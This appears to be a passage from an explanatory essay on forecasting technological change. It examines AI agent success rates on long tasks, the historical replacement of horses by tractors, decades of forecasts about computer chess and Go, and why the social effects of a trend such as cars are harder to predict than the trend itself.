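The formula also assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody corrects a mistake. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a similar model in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. The model predicts that tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50 percent of the time. But according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

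That paper warns that an average over many jobs cannot show whether the risk of failure at each step changes during a job, because it mixes easy and hard jobs. Suppose every job has 20 steps, and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time in the easy half of jobs and 80 percent of the time in the hard half. The average step succeeds 89.5 percent of the time, which implies that 11 percent of jobs succeed. In fact 41 percent do, nearly all of them easy. The risk seems to fall during a job only because the hard jobs fail early and leave mostly easy ones.

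Measured success rates on chains of tasks have been both higher and lower than the formula p^n predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 percent of single segments of a software workflow, which implies a 35 percent success rate for 20 segments in a row, but it achieved 72.7 percent. The difference probably comes partly from the grading, which skips some of the earlier checks in a long chain, and partly from real competence. In *h1* (2025), a model trained on single school mathematics problems solved 86.8 percent of them but only 6.7 percent of chains of four, where the formula predicts 57 percent. Training on linked problems improved results on the longer chains. Greater reliability on single steps does make longer jobs possible, but p^n is a poor guide to when a particular job will become feasible.

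### When thresholds lie at many levels

Each of these mechanisms describes a single contest, purchase or job. A society contains millions of these, with thresholds at different levels, so the total effect can be gradual even if every switch is abrupt.

Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape and computer performance as water slowly flooding it. He placed arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. By 1998, computers had displaced human calculators and record clerks, and the water had reached the foothills. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

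How much land disappears each year depends on how fast the water rises and how much land lies just above it. If 100 tasks are spread evenly over 50 metres of height and the water rises one metre a year, it reaches two tasks a year. If 80 of them instead lie between 20 and 22 metres, very little happens for twenty years, and then the water covers those 80 in two years. In either case, a person who works on one small patch may experience a sudden flood.

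The picture leaves out how the flooded land might affect the water. Thompson's *AI* (2023) reproduces the 2017 version by the physicist Max Tegmark, who singled out the height at which machines can design AI. He suggested that above that height, machines could drive the rise themselves, perhaps much faster than people had. The effects would then speed up because the trend itself had sped up.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) measured how well language models perform text-based tasks from nearly the full range of American occupations. The researchers gave 41 models realistic examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of each job then judged whether a manager would accept the results without edits.

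The models' success rate dropped only gently as tasks got longer. From an average of 60 percent, a tenfold increase in the time the task takes a person lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points, and roughly half of the job families showed no clear decline. If long tasks were chains of fragile steps, the drop should have been steep. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 to 70 percent. Newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts.

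Mertens and colleagues estimate that AI time horizons, the length of task completed at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months. But because their curve of success against task length is so flat, each doubling raises the success rate on a task of fixed length by only about two percentage points. On a steep curve, the same doubling could take AI from usually failing a task to usually succeeding. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 if the pace holds, and treat that as a fast scenario.

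The study is limited evidence that AI will take over tasks gradually. It covers only tasks with a substantial written component that seemed suitable for language models, so its sample is concentrated near the edge of what models can do. An average success rate of 60 percent could also mean that models almost always succeed at some tasks and almost never at others. In that case, the average could rise smoothly while models abruptly took over individual tasks, one after another, displacing the people who do them.

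### Andy Jones on horses, chess and his own job

The best-known short argument for sudden effects comes from Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who gave it as a five-minute talk in the summer of 2025 and published it that December as *Horses*. According to *Horses*, people invented steam engines in 1700 and improved them by 20 percent a decade for 200 years. For the first 120 years, "horses didn't notice at all". Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90 percent of the horses in the United States disappeared.

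His next example is chess, where programs gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000, he says, a human grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 percent.

Jones then turns to AI, where worldwide spending on data centres had reached the equivalent of 2 percent of US GDP a year. It had doubled steadily for several years, and signed deals suggested that it would keep doubling for a few more. His own work changed less steadily. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. That December, Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, staff were getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at a thousandth of what Jones cost. He hoped that people would get the two decades that horses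 had, but expected "a lot less".

The chess figures are inconsistent. A score of 90 percent corresponds to a lead of about 382 Elo points, so going from winning 90 percent to losing 90 percent takes a change of about 763 points, or some 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years a program would gain 500 points, enough to cut the grandmaster's score from 81 to 19 percent. The starting date is also doubtful, because Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997. The swing Jones describes does follow from the Elo formula, but more slowly than he says.

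Jones's own case fits a crossover in cost better than one in skill. Claude took over about 3,200 questions a month from the staff but answered more than nine times that number. New employees probably asked far more questions once they could do so without interrupting anyone, though there may also have been more new employees. Jones did not measure over time how well Claude answered these questions. The steady trend he describes is in spending, so his case shows that a switch can happen within six months, but not how a measured ability approached its threshold. Answering questions was also only part of his job.

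### What happened to the horses

Steam greatly increased the demand for horses long before anything replaced them. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.5 million in 1910, and the number of horses in London rose from 11,000 in 1800 to 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web.

Railways caused much of this growth. Trains carried goods between stations, but horses had to haul them to the first station and from the last one to the customer. Morris (2007) reports in *From Horse Power to Horsepower* that the number of teamsters, who drove the wagons, rose by 328 percent in ten large American cities between 1870 and 1900, while the population rose by 105 percent. Railway companies tended to own the largest fleets of horses. Philadelphia at first banned steam engines from the city centre for fear of fire and explosions, so horses pulled the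 railway cars to their depots, according to *Horses* in The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. *horse drawn society* (2008) reports that a British railway company paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type five years later.

Steam engines and horses were therefore complements, meaning that more of one raised the demand for the other. The Wilson Quarterly's *Animal Power* (2009), a review of a book by the historian Ann Norton Greene, gives her main reason, which is that steam engines could not move about freely and so needed millions of horses to do what they could not. In 1890 engines already mattered and would eventually replace horses, though an observer could have concluded otherwise from the growing number of horses.

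Electric streetcars, motor vehicles and tractors replaced horses "function by function", in Morris's words. Electric streetcars had taken over most of the horses' passenger routes in Philadelphia by 1900. Americans bought 4,192 cars in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, when traffic counts in New York first showed more cars than horses. People at the time calculated that a car was cheaper to own and run than a horse-drawn vehicle. Motor trucks replaced what remained of horse-drawn freight in the 1920s.

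Horses disappeared from cities earlier than from farms, though estimates of the decline differ widely. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia puts the drop in American cities at 50 percent between 1910 and 1930. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) cites an official's estimates that the number of horses and mules off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. If those figures are right, this was the kind of collapse Jones describes, but it was nearly over before the one he describes began.

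But most horses worked on farms, where the decline took much longer. Olmstead and Rhode estimated how much pulling power on American farms came from animals and how much from tractors.

| Year | Animal power (million horsepower) | Tractors' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 97% |

Animal power on farms fell by about half between 1930 and 1950, not by 90 percent as Jones claims. The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and did not drop below 3 million until about 1960, so a fall of about 90 percent took four decades rather than two. The decline was fairly even, with farms losing 3 to 6 million horsepower of animal power in each decade between 1920 and 1960.

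The sudden change came in breeding. Horse breeders compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising it, and they stopped breeding when that ratio fell. In six major breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) typically fell by more than two-thirds between about 1915 and the mid-1920s. By then horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of new investment in farm power, though they still supplied most of the power in use. Because the existing animals kept working, a count of horses in 1925 would not have shown that farmers and breeders had largely decided to stop replacing them. The horses' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

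The decline in farm horses and mules also took longer because the threshold at which a tractor became worthwhile varied from farm to farm. Early tractors could plough but could not cultivate between rows of growing crops until International Harvester introduced the Farmall in the mid-1920s. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules as well. Olmstead and Rhode argue that farmers faced "myriad possible thresholds", rather than the single farm size that economic historians have often looked for. These thresholds depended on the task, the size of the tractor and the team, and whether the farmer could hire help at busy times.

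Horses became cheaper as tractors improved, whereas the rival in the chess table does not change. Adjusted for inflation, a grown horse in 1925 cost less than half as much as in 1915, and cheaper feed made horses cheaper to keep. In one group of southern states where only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor, horse prices had fallen by half in five years, partly because tractors and motor vehicles were displacing animals elsewhere. By making horses cheaper, tractors in the north helped delay the adoption of tractors in the south.

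### What engine progress measured

If "20 percent better" means more work from the same fuel, the usual sense of engine efficiency, Jones's measure is a poor guide to when engines could replace horses. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes late nineteenth-century steam tractors that were powerful but weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and could explode. A more efficient boiler would not have made them usable on most farms.

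The tractors that replaced horses ran on petrol instead of steam. The first commercial petrol tractors, sold in 1902, were nearly as heavy as steam tractors. Within about fifteen years, manufacturers had reduced the weight of typical models to between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds and the price to below $1,000. In 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his small Fordson from $625 to $395.

Price explains only part of the switch. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that cheaper tractors and fuel relative to farm wages account for about 22 percent of the spread of tractors between 1920 and 1960, and larger farms for another 8 percent. Most of the rest is a time trend, which they attribute largely to better machines and to farmers learning about them. No single series would have given a forecaster in 1900 a reliable date for the horse's replacement. Engine efficiency would have been an especially poor guide, because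 it improved throughout the decades when steam raised the demand for horses.

### How far the examples reach

Jones picked three cases in which the machine won, so they can illustrate what happens when a trend crosses a threshold, but not how often trends get that far. Aircraft speeds, for example, rose rapidly for decades, but Concorde was retired in 2003 before supersonic travel had changed most passengers' lives.

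His examples do count against the common inference that a trend with no effect so far must be far from its threshold. A chess program rated 400 points below a grandmaster scores only 9 percent against him, but if it gains 50 points a year, it will catch up in eight years. A lack of effect doesn't show that the threshold is near either, because a program 1,200 points behind also loses nearly every game and would need 24 years to catch up at the same rate. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the gap. Chess players could do this with Elo ratings, but farmers had to estimate their gap task by task, and Jones offers no comparable measure for the questions that Claude took over.

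## Computer chess and Go

Chess is an unusually good test of technology forecasts, because experts spent forty years naming dates for the defeat of the world champion. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists the landmarks on the Elo scale as 2200 for a master, 2400 for an international master and 2500 for a grandmaster. Only 11 people had reached 2800 when he wrote. Deep Blue beat one of them, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997.

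### Forty years of forecasts

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took 39 years, as *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) points out. Programs in 1958 played at a rating of about 800, and the best humans at roughly 2700 by later estimates, so the prediction required a gain of nearly 200 points a year. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon later noted he had been off by a factor of four.

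David Levy, the Scottish champion, made the best-known bet on computer chess at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. He had just beaten the AI researcher John McCarthy, who predicted that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, bet £500 that it would not, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Other researchers joined McCarthy's side and raised the total to £1,250. One of them, Seymour Papert, thought five years would be enough. In 1973 Levy wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and that no program was likely to become even an international master before the year 2000.

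Many chess experts shared his low opinion of the machines. In 1976 the psychologist Eliot Hearst, a strong player himself, wrote that a current program could beat a master only if the master blundered, "perhaps in a drunken stupor while playing 50 games simultaneously". Hearst was describing the programs of the day and did not say how good they would become. Two years later, Chess 4.7 won a game against Levy under match conditions.

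Levy won that match, and his bet, by 3½ to 1½. He played quiet moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could calculate, and lost only when he tried a sharp attacking game. But he had changed his mind about the future. In a 1979 interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he expected computers to become at least a hundred thousand times faster within a decade, and a program to eventually become a "terrifyingly good world champion". He also won a second, five-year bet. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the score he had predicted.

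At the 1981 North American computer chess championship, programmers and officials guessed when a machine would become chess champion. Their answers ranged from five years to never, and the most common was around 2000. Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1981* lists Craig Stinson's article about the event under the 1981 championship, though people often date the guesses to 1982, when the article came out.

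In 1986 Levy tried a more systematic method. He plotted the ratings that programs had achieved in events against humans since 1967 and fitted a straight line to them. The line reached the world champion's level in 1994, according to a summary of his book in the Usenet discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993). Levy later remembered the line as reaching that level in exactly 1997. The 1993 summary is probably more reliable because its author did not yet know the outcome.

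The same book reported a poll of 43 computer scientists and strong players at the 1989 world computer championship. Excluding answers of "never", the average answer was 2005, and the median was about 2000. The next table compares these and other forecasts with what happened.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Year of champion's defeat | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | by 1968 | 29 years early |
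| 1981 | Monroe Newborn, programmer | by 1986 | 11 years early |
| 1981 | Michael Valvo, tournament director | about 1991 | 6 years early |
| 1981 | Kathe and Dan Spracklen, programmers | about 1996 | 1 year early |
| 1981 | Ken Thompson, programmer | after 2001 | over 4 years late |
| 1986 | Levy's straight line | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Thought's designer | 1994 | 3 years early |
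| 1989 | Average of the poll | 2005 | 8 years late |
| 1989 | Levy's own answer in the poll | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1989 | David Cahlander | never | – |
| 1990 | Ray Kurzweil, inventor | by 1998 | correct |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt, programmer | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

Kurzweil's forecast comes from his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, as quoted in AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*. Predictions that came true are more likely to be remembered, so the table cannot show how accurate chess forecasters were in general. The 1989 poll is better evidence because it recorded everyone's answer before the event.

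### Who expected a halt

Most of these forecasters thought a machine would win eventually and disagreed only about the pace. Simon and Newell were much too optimistic, at a time when nobody had ratings to extrapolate. Hyatt became too pessimistic by studying the remaining problems closely. In 1989 his forecast was the year 2000, but by 1993 he had spent years on the problem of the isolated passed pawn, which can win or lose a game. He could usually tell which it would do, but his program could not look far enough ahead to find out. He concluded that programs needed much better chess knowledge before they could beat someone like Kasparov.

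Few people expected progress to stop for good. Kasparov told an interviewer in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, though he thought computers would help players prepare. Cahlander answered "never" in the poll, as did some people at the 1981 championship, but these accounts do not include their reasons.

Ken Thompson expected progress in computer chess to stall temporarily. He had helped build Belle, one of the two strongest programs of 1981, which examined more than 100,000 positions a second. A November 1981 Usenet post in *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) reported his view that brute-force search might have "hit a brick wall", because the best programs were barely masters. Thompson thought it would take another 25 to 30 years to produce a champion. The post's author expected the champion program to combine search with a database of up to hundreds of thousands of chess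 patterns.

This informed forecast of a plateau in one method was wrong. Over the next 16 years, engineers built special chips that searched far faster, and Deep Blue won with a later version of that method. The IBM team also added a great deal of chess knowledge, so Hyatt was partly right about what machines lacked.

Levy's judgement was less accurate than his own graph. In the 1989 poll he answered 2014, twenty years later than the date his line had given in 1986. He underestimated progress again before the 1997 match. Kasparov had won the first match, in 1996, by 4–2, and Levy put Deep Blue 150 to 200 points below him. He did not believe IBM could close the gap in 15 months. He explained in the Computer History Museum interview that he was used to "people predicting progress faster than it came", an experience that had served him well for three decades and won him two bets.

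His doubt in 1997 was not unreasonable. At the usual pace of improvement, a gap of that size would take about four years to close, and the match was close enough for luck to matter. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed was a draw. In the last game, he played two well-known opening moves in the wrong order and lost quickly. Levy (1997), in *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, reviewed two decades of forecasts and compared them with extrapolations of search speed and playing strength. He concluded that Deep Blue was among the world's top four players, and later said that Kasparov had probably still been slightly stronger.

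Forecasters also had to decide whether defeat meant losing a single game or a whole match. One participant in the 1993 discussion guessed that a machine would win a game against the champion in 1996 and a match in 2020. He was right about the game, but a machine won a match in 1997, 23 years earlier than he guessed. Another participant thought a match would never take place, because no champion would agree to play once machines had a real chance of winning. Kasparov did agree, for a share of a large prize fund, and IBM declined to play him again after its machine won.

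### How the ratings rose

AI Impacts puts the first complete chess program at about 800 Elo in 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902 on an ordinary personal computer, above the highest rating any human had achieved by then. The best program was rated 3558 in July 2020. By these figures, programs gained an average of 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and 47 points a year from 2006 to 2020. The 1957 rating is poorly sourced, but an error of 200 points would change the early average by only about four points a year.

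Programs' ratings therefore rose at about the same pace before and after they passed the highest human rating. Nothing in the programs' design made the level of the best human players special, though Kasparov had expected machines to level off just below it.

When machines overtook humans depends on which machines one counts. Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years before Rybka passed the human record, and the best home program of 1997 was rated only 2418. Levy had expected home computers to improve much faster. In 1978 he told the German journalist Wolfram Runkel that in perhaps five years, shops would sell machines as strong as Chess 4.6, then the best program in the world. Runkel's article, translated in Friedel (2019), gives Chess 4.6 a rating of 2270. No commercial machine reached that level on the main Swedish rating list until the mid-1990s.

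The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by having them play one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts searched the ratings from 1984 to 2018 for sudden jumps and found none as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years. It came partly from a much better version of the chess program Rybka and partly from faster test computers, which the association introduced at the same time.

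After that jump, the top rating hardly moved for five years, from 3238 at the end of 2008 to 3241 at the end of 2013. It then rose by another 332 points over the next seven years, so chess programs had not reached their ceiling in 2013. From the end of 2007, just before the jump, to the end of 2013, the average gain was 51 points a year, slightly faster than the long-term trend.

The list's ratings leveled off again after 2020, and it closed at the end of 2023 with a top rating of 3586. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), Stockfish 15 had the same rating as Stockfish 13. But programs kept improving by other measures. The Stockfish developers report that version 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 and wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses.

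Current top ratings depend on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes one list, based on games from shuffled starting positions, that Stockfish 18 led at 3829. Pohl (2026), who runs another set of tests, gives Stockfish 19 a fixed value of 3905 and rates other programs against it. He calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because these numbers no longer correspond to human ratings. The difference between the 2020 figure and Pohl's therefore does not measure six years of progress.

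Draws are one reason ratings are hard to interpret at this level. Regan (2014) calculated in *The New Chess World Champion* that if a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against a program, the program's rating against humans cannot exceed about 3600. A rating of 4000 would mean allowing only one draw in 500 games. The same reasoning applies to games between programs. In the final of a leading computer championship in 2014, only 11 of 64 games had a winner. Regan suggested that the best programs might already be able to draw one game in five against any opponent, which would put the ceiling below 3700.

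Several lists now show ratings above that level. This does not disprove the calculation, because the lists have different reference points and testers often choose lopsided openings to reduce draws. Regan also mentioned other estimates of the ceiling, from below 3500 to 4500, so experts disagreed by more than 1,000 points even about a game with fixed rules and excellent records.

### Diminishing returns from deeper search

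Thompson's brick wall was the claim that looking further ahead would eventually stop making programs much stronger. He had studied this by playing versions of Belle that differed only in how many half-moves they looked ahead against one another. Looking one half-move further made the program about 200 rating points stronger, though the gain was smaller at greater depths.

A program can look ahead only a limited distance because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, but a program that finds one strong reply to a bad move can reject the move without examining the other replies. As Regan explains, this can reduce the growth per half-move to about the square root of the number of legal moves, hence the roughly sixfold increase behind the forecast for Deep Thought's successor. Doubling a program's speed then lets it search about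 0.39 of a half-move deeper, which adds about 77 points at 200 points per half-move.

The early record fits this figure surprisingly well. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) reports that between 1956 and 1997 the best machines' ratings rose from 800 to over 2700, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 23 doublings, or nine extra half-moves, which gives a little over 80 points per doubling and 210 per half-move. But the machines also gained from better ideas, stored openings and stored endings, so the return from search alone must have been lower.

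Deep Blue examined about 270 times as many positions a second as Deep Thought. At 200 points for each extra half-move of search depth, that should have added about 620 points to its rating. Its score against Kasparov in 1997 corresponds to a rating of about 2850, only about 250 points above Deep Thought's. Six games give a very rough estimate, and the designers used part of the extra speed for things other than searching deeper. Still, Deep Blue fell far short of its designers' forecast and won because it needed a much smaller gain than they had predicted.

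In the same year, Andreas Junghanns and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported evidence of diminishing returns from extra search in chess. Other researchers had already found diminishing returns in checkers and Othello, but matches between chess programs had not shown them clearly. Junghanns and colleagues argued that chess programs still made so many mistakes that the effect was hard to see.

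In 2014, Regan wrote that the estimated gain from each doubling of computer speed had fallen from about 50 points a decade earlier to closer to 30. If speed doubles every two years, that is a drop from about 25 points a year to about 15.

| Gain per doubling of speed | Gain per year from faster computers |
|---|---|
| 77 points | 39 points |
| 50 points | 25 points |
| 30 points | 15 points |

At 30 points per doubling, hardware could account for only about a third of the 47 points a year that programs gained after 2006. Even that estimate may be too high, because clock speeds had stalled by then and chess programs got only 60 to 65 percent of the benefit of extra processors.

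Much of the rest came from better software. The Swedish list shows this because the association used the same test computer for years at a time.

| Years on the same test computer | Rise in top rating | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2001 to end of 2007 | 226 | 38 |
| End of 2008 to end of 2016 | 128 | 16 |
| End of 2017 to end of 2020 | 167 | 56 |

Programmers became much better at deciding which moves a program could examine briefly or skip, so a faster computer added more depth to the search. If each extra half-move requires only twice as much work instead of six times as much, doubling the speed lets the program search a whole half-move deeper, though that half-move may add fewer points than before. The gain in the last row came partly from a small neural network that Stockfish's developers added in 2020 to judge positions, which replaced much of the scoring that people had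 written by hand.

Returns from one input can therefore shrink for decades while the overall trend continues, provided the input keeps growing quickly and people find other ways to improve. Someone who had correctly measured the falling value of search in 1997 would still have needed to forecast software improvements to predict the overall trend. Steady progress was not guaranteed either, as the rate of 16 points a year in the middle row shows.

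### Go

After chess, people who wanted a harder test for machines turned to Go. The computer scientist David Wilkins was already arguing for Go at a conference in 1991, according to the programme in *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991). Go has far more legal moves than chess, and programmers could not find a simple way to score an unfinished position. In the late 1990s, strong players could give the best programs a head start of 25 to 30 stones and still win. A few weeks after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go.

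Regan reached a similar number in a December 2014 post, but rejected it. He measured a game's depth by counting the steps between a beginner and the world champion, where a player scores 75 percent against someone one step lower. Chess had about 11 steps, the Japanese game shogi 14 and Go 25. Computers were then close to the top in shogi. In chess, they had taken about nine years per step, and at that pace the 11 steps between shogi and Go would take 99 years. Regan warned Go players not to count on this, because better algorithms had sometimes produced sudden gains. Two days after publishing the post, he added that neural networks trained on professional games had just made a leap.

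Fifteen months later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the age, by 4–1.

Progress had sped up well before AlphaGo. From 2006, programmers used Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out a position many times, partly at random, and favours the moves that lead to the most wins. In 2008 the program MoGo, given a head start of nine stones, beat a professional. In 2012 the program Zen, given only four, beat another professional, Takemiya Masaki. Progress then seemed to stall, and programs still needed about four stones in 2014. That year Rémi Coulom, who had helped develop the method, guessed that beating a top professional without a head start might take another ten years.

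AlphaGo fits the trend in computer Go measured from 2008, but measured from 2012 it was a leap after a flat period. Programs beat professionals with a nine-stone handicap in 2008 and a four-stone handicap in 2012. A straight line through those results reaches an even match in 2015, and AlphaGo first beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015. In DeepMind's own tests, however, AlphaGo running on a single machine was rated nearly 1,000 Elo points above the best commercial program. The handicap results come from a few individual games, so the line is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the date. DeepMind also had much more computing power and money than earlier Go programmers, whose progress was slow partly because people had spent so little on the problem.

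At about the same time, computers also beat people at Arimaa, which its inventor had designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. In late 2014, Regan described humans as comfortably defending the game's $12,000 prize, which had six years left to run. A program won it the following spring.

### Effects on players

In 1978 Runkel asked whether machines would spoil chess. The president of the Manhattan Chess Club had been outraged for two days after losing to one, and compared the loss to seeing a machine write better plays than Shakespeare. Levy was more cheerful, pointing out in Friedel's translation that people still ran the hundred metres although cars were faster. He expected computers to give everyone a practice partner, so that more people would play, and play better.

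He was largely right about preparation. Professionals now spend much of their time checking openings with programs, and players at every level can have a program on their phones that plays better than any human coach. Organisers stopped adjourning long games overnight because players could use the break to consult a computer. Programs also changed the style of play. The former champion Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero, a chess-playing successor to AlphaGo, his "hero", and commentators noticed its influence on his games, as AI Impacts records.

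For a time, people and programs played better together than either did alone. Levy beat a team of Chess 4.7 and one of its programmers in the 1970s, and Kasparov promoted a similar form of the game in 1998. In 2005 Levy still thought it very clear that a grandmaster with a program was much stronger than the program alone. That advantage has since almost disappeared, because a person who overrules a modern program is usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly every top-level game now ends in a draw.

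Runkel also foresaw cheating, and asked whether players would take their electronic helpers to tournaments and consult them in the toilet. Levy predicted security checks like those at airports. In 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in France, and the world federation later took away his title. Major tournaments now scan players for electronic devices, and investigators compare a suspect's moves with those a computer would choose. Cheating is a much larger problem online, where nobody can see what else is on a player's screen.

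Chess kept its audience. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered accounts in late 2022, though one person can have several. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many new players, so computers explain only part of the growth. They make chess easier to watch because a program can show who is winning at every moment. In 1978 the grandmaster David Bronstein imagined fast games in which players would explain their thinking to the audience. In *Chess of the Third Millennium*, the translator of Bronstein and Smolian (1978) compares this idea to today's online broadcasts.

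Professional players also kept their jobs, because the public pays to see people compete. The prize fund for the world chess championship was about $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, not adjusted for inflation. Disputes among chess organisations and the search for sponsors also affected these sums, so they are poor evidence of what computers did to players' incomes. Some players found the change hard to accept. When Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, he said that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat.

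The best measurement of how a superhuman program affected human play comes from Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using a strong program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then improved clearly after AlphaGo. Players also departed from known sequences more often, and their new moves were better than earlier ones had been. Because a program graded the moves, players who adopted its style would tend to score well, but such programs are much stronger than any human, so agreeing with them more often is probably a real improvement.

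### How far chess and Go can guide other forecasts

Forecasting how well computers will play games avoids many of the difficulties of forecasting other technologies. Everyone agrees on the rules, each game produces a clear result, and ratings put humans and machines on a common scale. A programmer can also test a change by running thousands of games overnight. Office work has no similar score, and it may take months to learn whether a decision was good.

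The machines also faced no barriers to adoption. Deep Blue did not need a licence, a trained workforce or a customer willing to replace existing equipment. Its win was enough to produce the widely forecast effect the same day. Later programs spread almost as easily, because a player could install one in minutes and stop using it without penalty.

Mastery of chess had little effect outside the game. Simon and Newell had placed their chess prediction beside others about mathematical discovery, music and psychology, as if the same progress would soon lead to all of them. But a program could become chess champion without being able to do anything else. McCarthy had foreseen this disappointment by 1978. When he paid Levy, he wrote that he didn't mind losing the bet, because he had expected to win it with an intelligent program, and the strongest programs now relied on brute force.

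Forecasters who extended the ratings therefore predicted to within a few years when machines would beat the champion, but they could not infer from the ratings how much the victory would matter. Anyone who expected in 1990 that computer chess would level off before it changed ordinary life would have been wrong about the plateau, though computer chess did leave ordinary life almost unchanged.

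## Why a trend is easier to see than its effects

A forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still have little idea what effects it will have. Forecasters could use the ratings of chess programs to estimate roughly when a machine would beat the champion, but not to predict that players would cheat with phones hidden in toilets or that online chess would attract an audience. A measure such as speed or price doesn't show what people will be able to do with the technology at each level. People then rearrange their work and homes around the technology, and some of the largest effects appear only when many people use it at once.

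### The car and the traffic problem

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov thought it was easy to predict an automobile in 1880 but "very hard to predict a traffic problem". O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, traces the remark to a 1953 essay, probably "Social Science Fiction". In a later essay, quoted in the forum post *Asimov on science fiction*, Asimov added that the important prediction about radio was the soap opera, and the important one about the atomic bomb was the nuclear stalemate.

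Asimov, writing with seventy years of hindsight, made predicting the car sound too easy. In early forecasts listed by the US Federal Highway Administration, experts predicted that people would call for a blimp as casually as for a buggy, and that trolley railways would cure overcrowding in cities. One expected electric carriages to replace horses, but according to the agency, nobody came close to foreseeing the modern car and highway.

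Some people did foresee social effects. In 1901 H. G. Wells predicted that faster transport would spread cities out into vast suburbs. He assumed that most people would accept a daily journey of up to about an hour each way. If people walk, that gives a city a radius of about four miles. If they travel at 30 miles an hour, the radius is 30 miles and the area is 56 times as large. Wells could predict the effect of higher speeds because he also estimated how long people will spend travelling, which changes much less than speed does.

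Traffic jams are harder to foresee because they depend on how many other people drive. Suppose a bridge can take 2,000 cars an hour and cars arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a car needs to get through, in hours, is

time = 1 / (2,000 − cars arriving per hour)

| Cars arriving per hour | Average time |
|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| 1,800 | 18 seconds |
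| 1,980 | 3 minutes |

Doubling the traffic from 500 to 1,000 cars an hour barely changes the delay, while the last 10 percent makes it ten times as long. If 2,200 cars arrive every hour, the queue keeps growing, and after two hours the last driver waits about 12 minutes. An engineer who tested a car on an empty road would learn none of this. A second bridge may not solve the problem for long, because it makes living further out practical and so brings more cars.

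Even people inside the industry missed effects of this kind. Engineering & Science, a Caltech magazine, later checked the forecasts of a man who left Caltech in 1957 for a senior job in styling at General Motors. He had forecast up to twenty years ahead without mentioning air pollution from cars or government regulation of carmakers, even though he had worked near Los Angeles, which was already known for its smog.

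### From component counts to home computers

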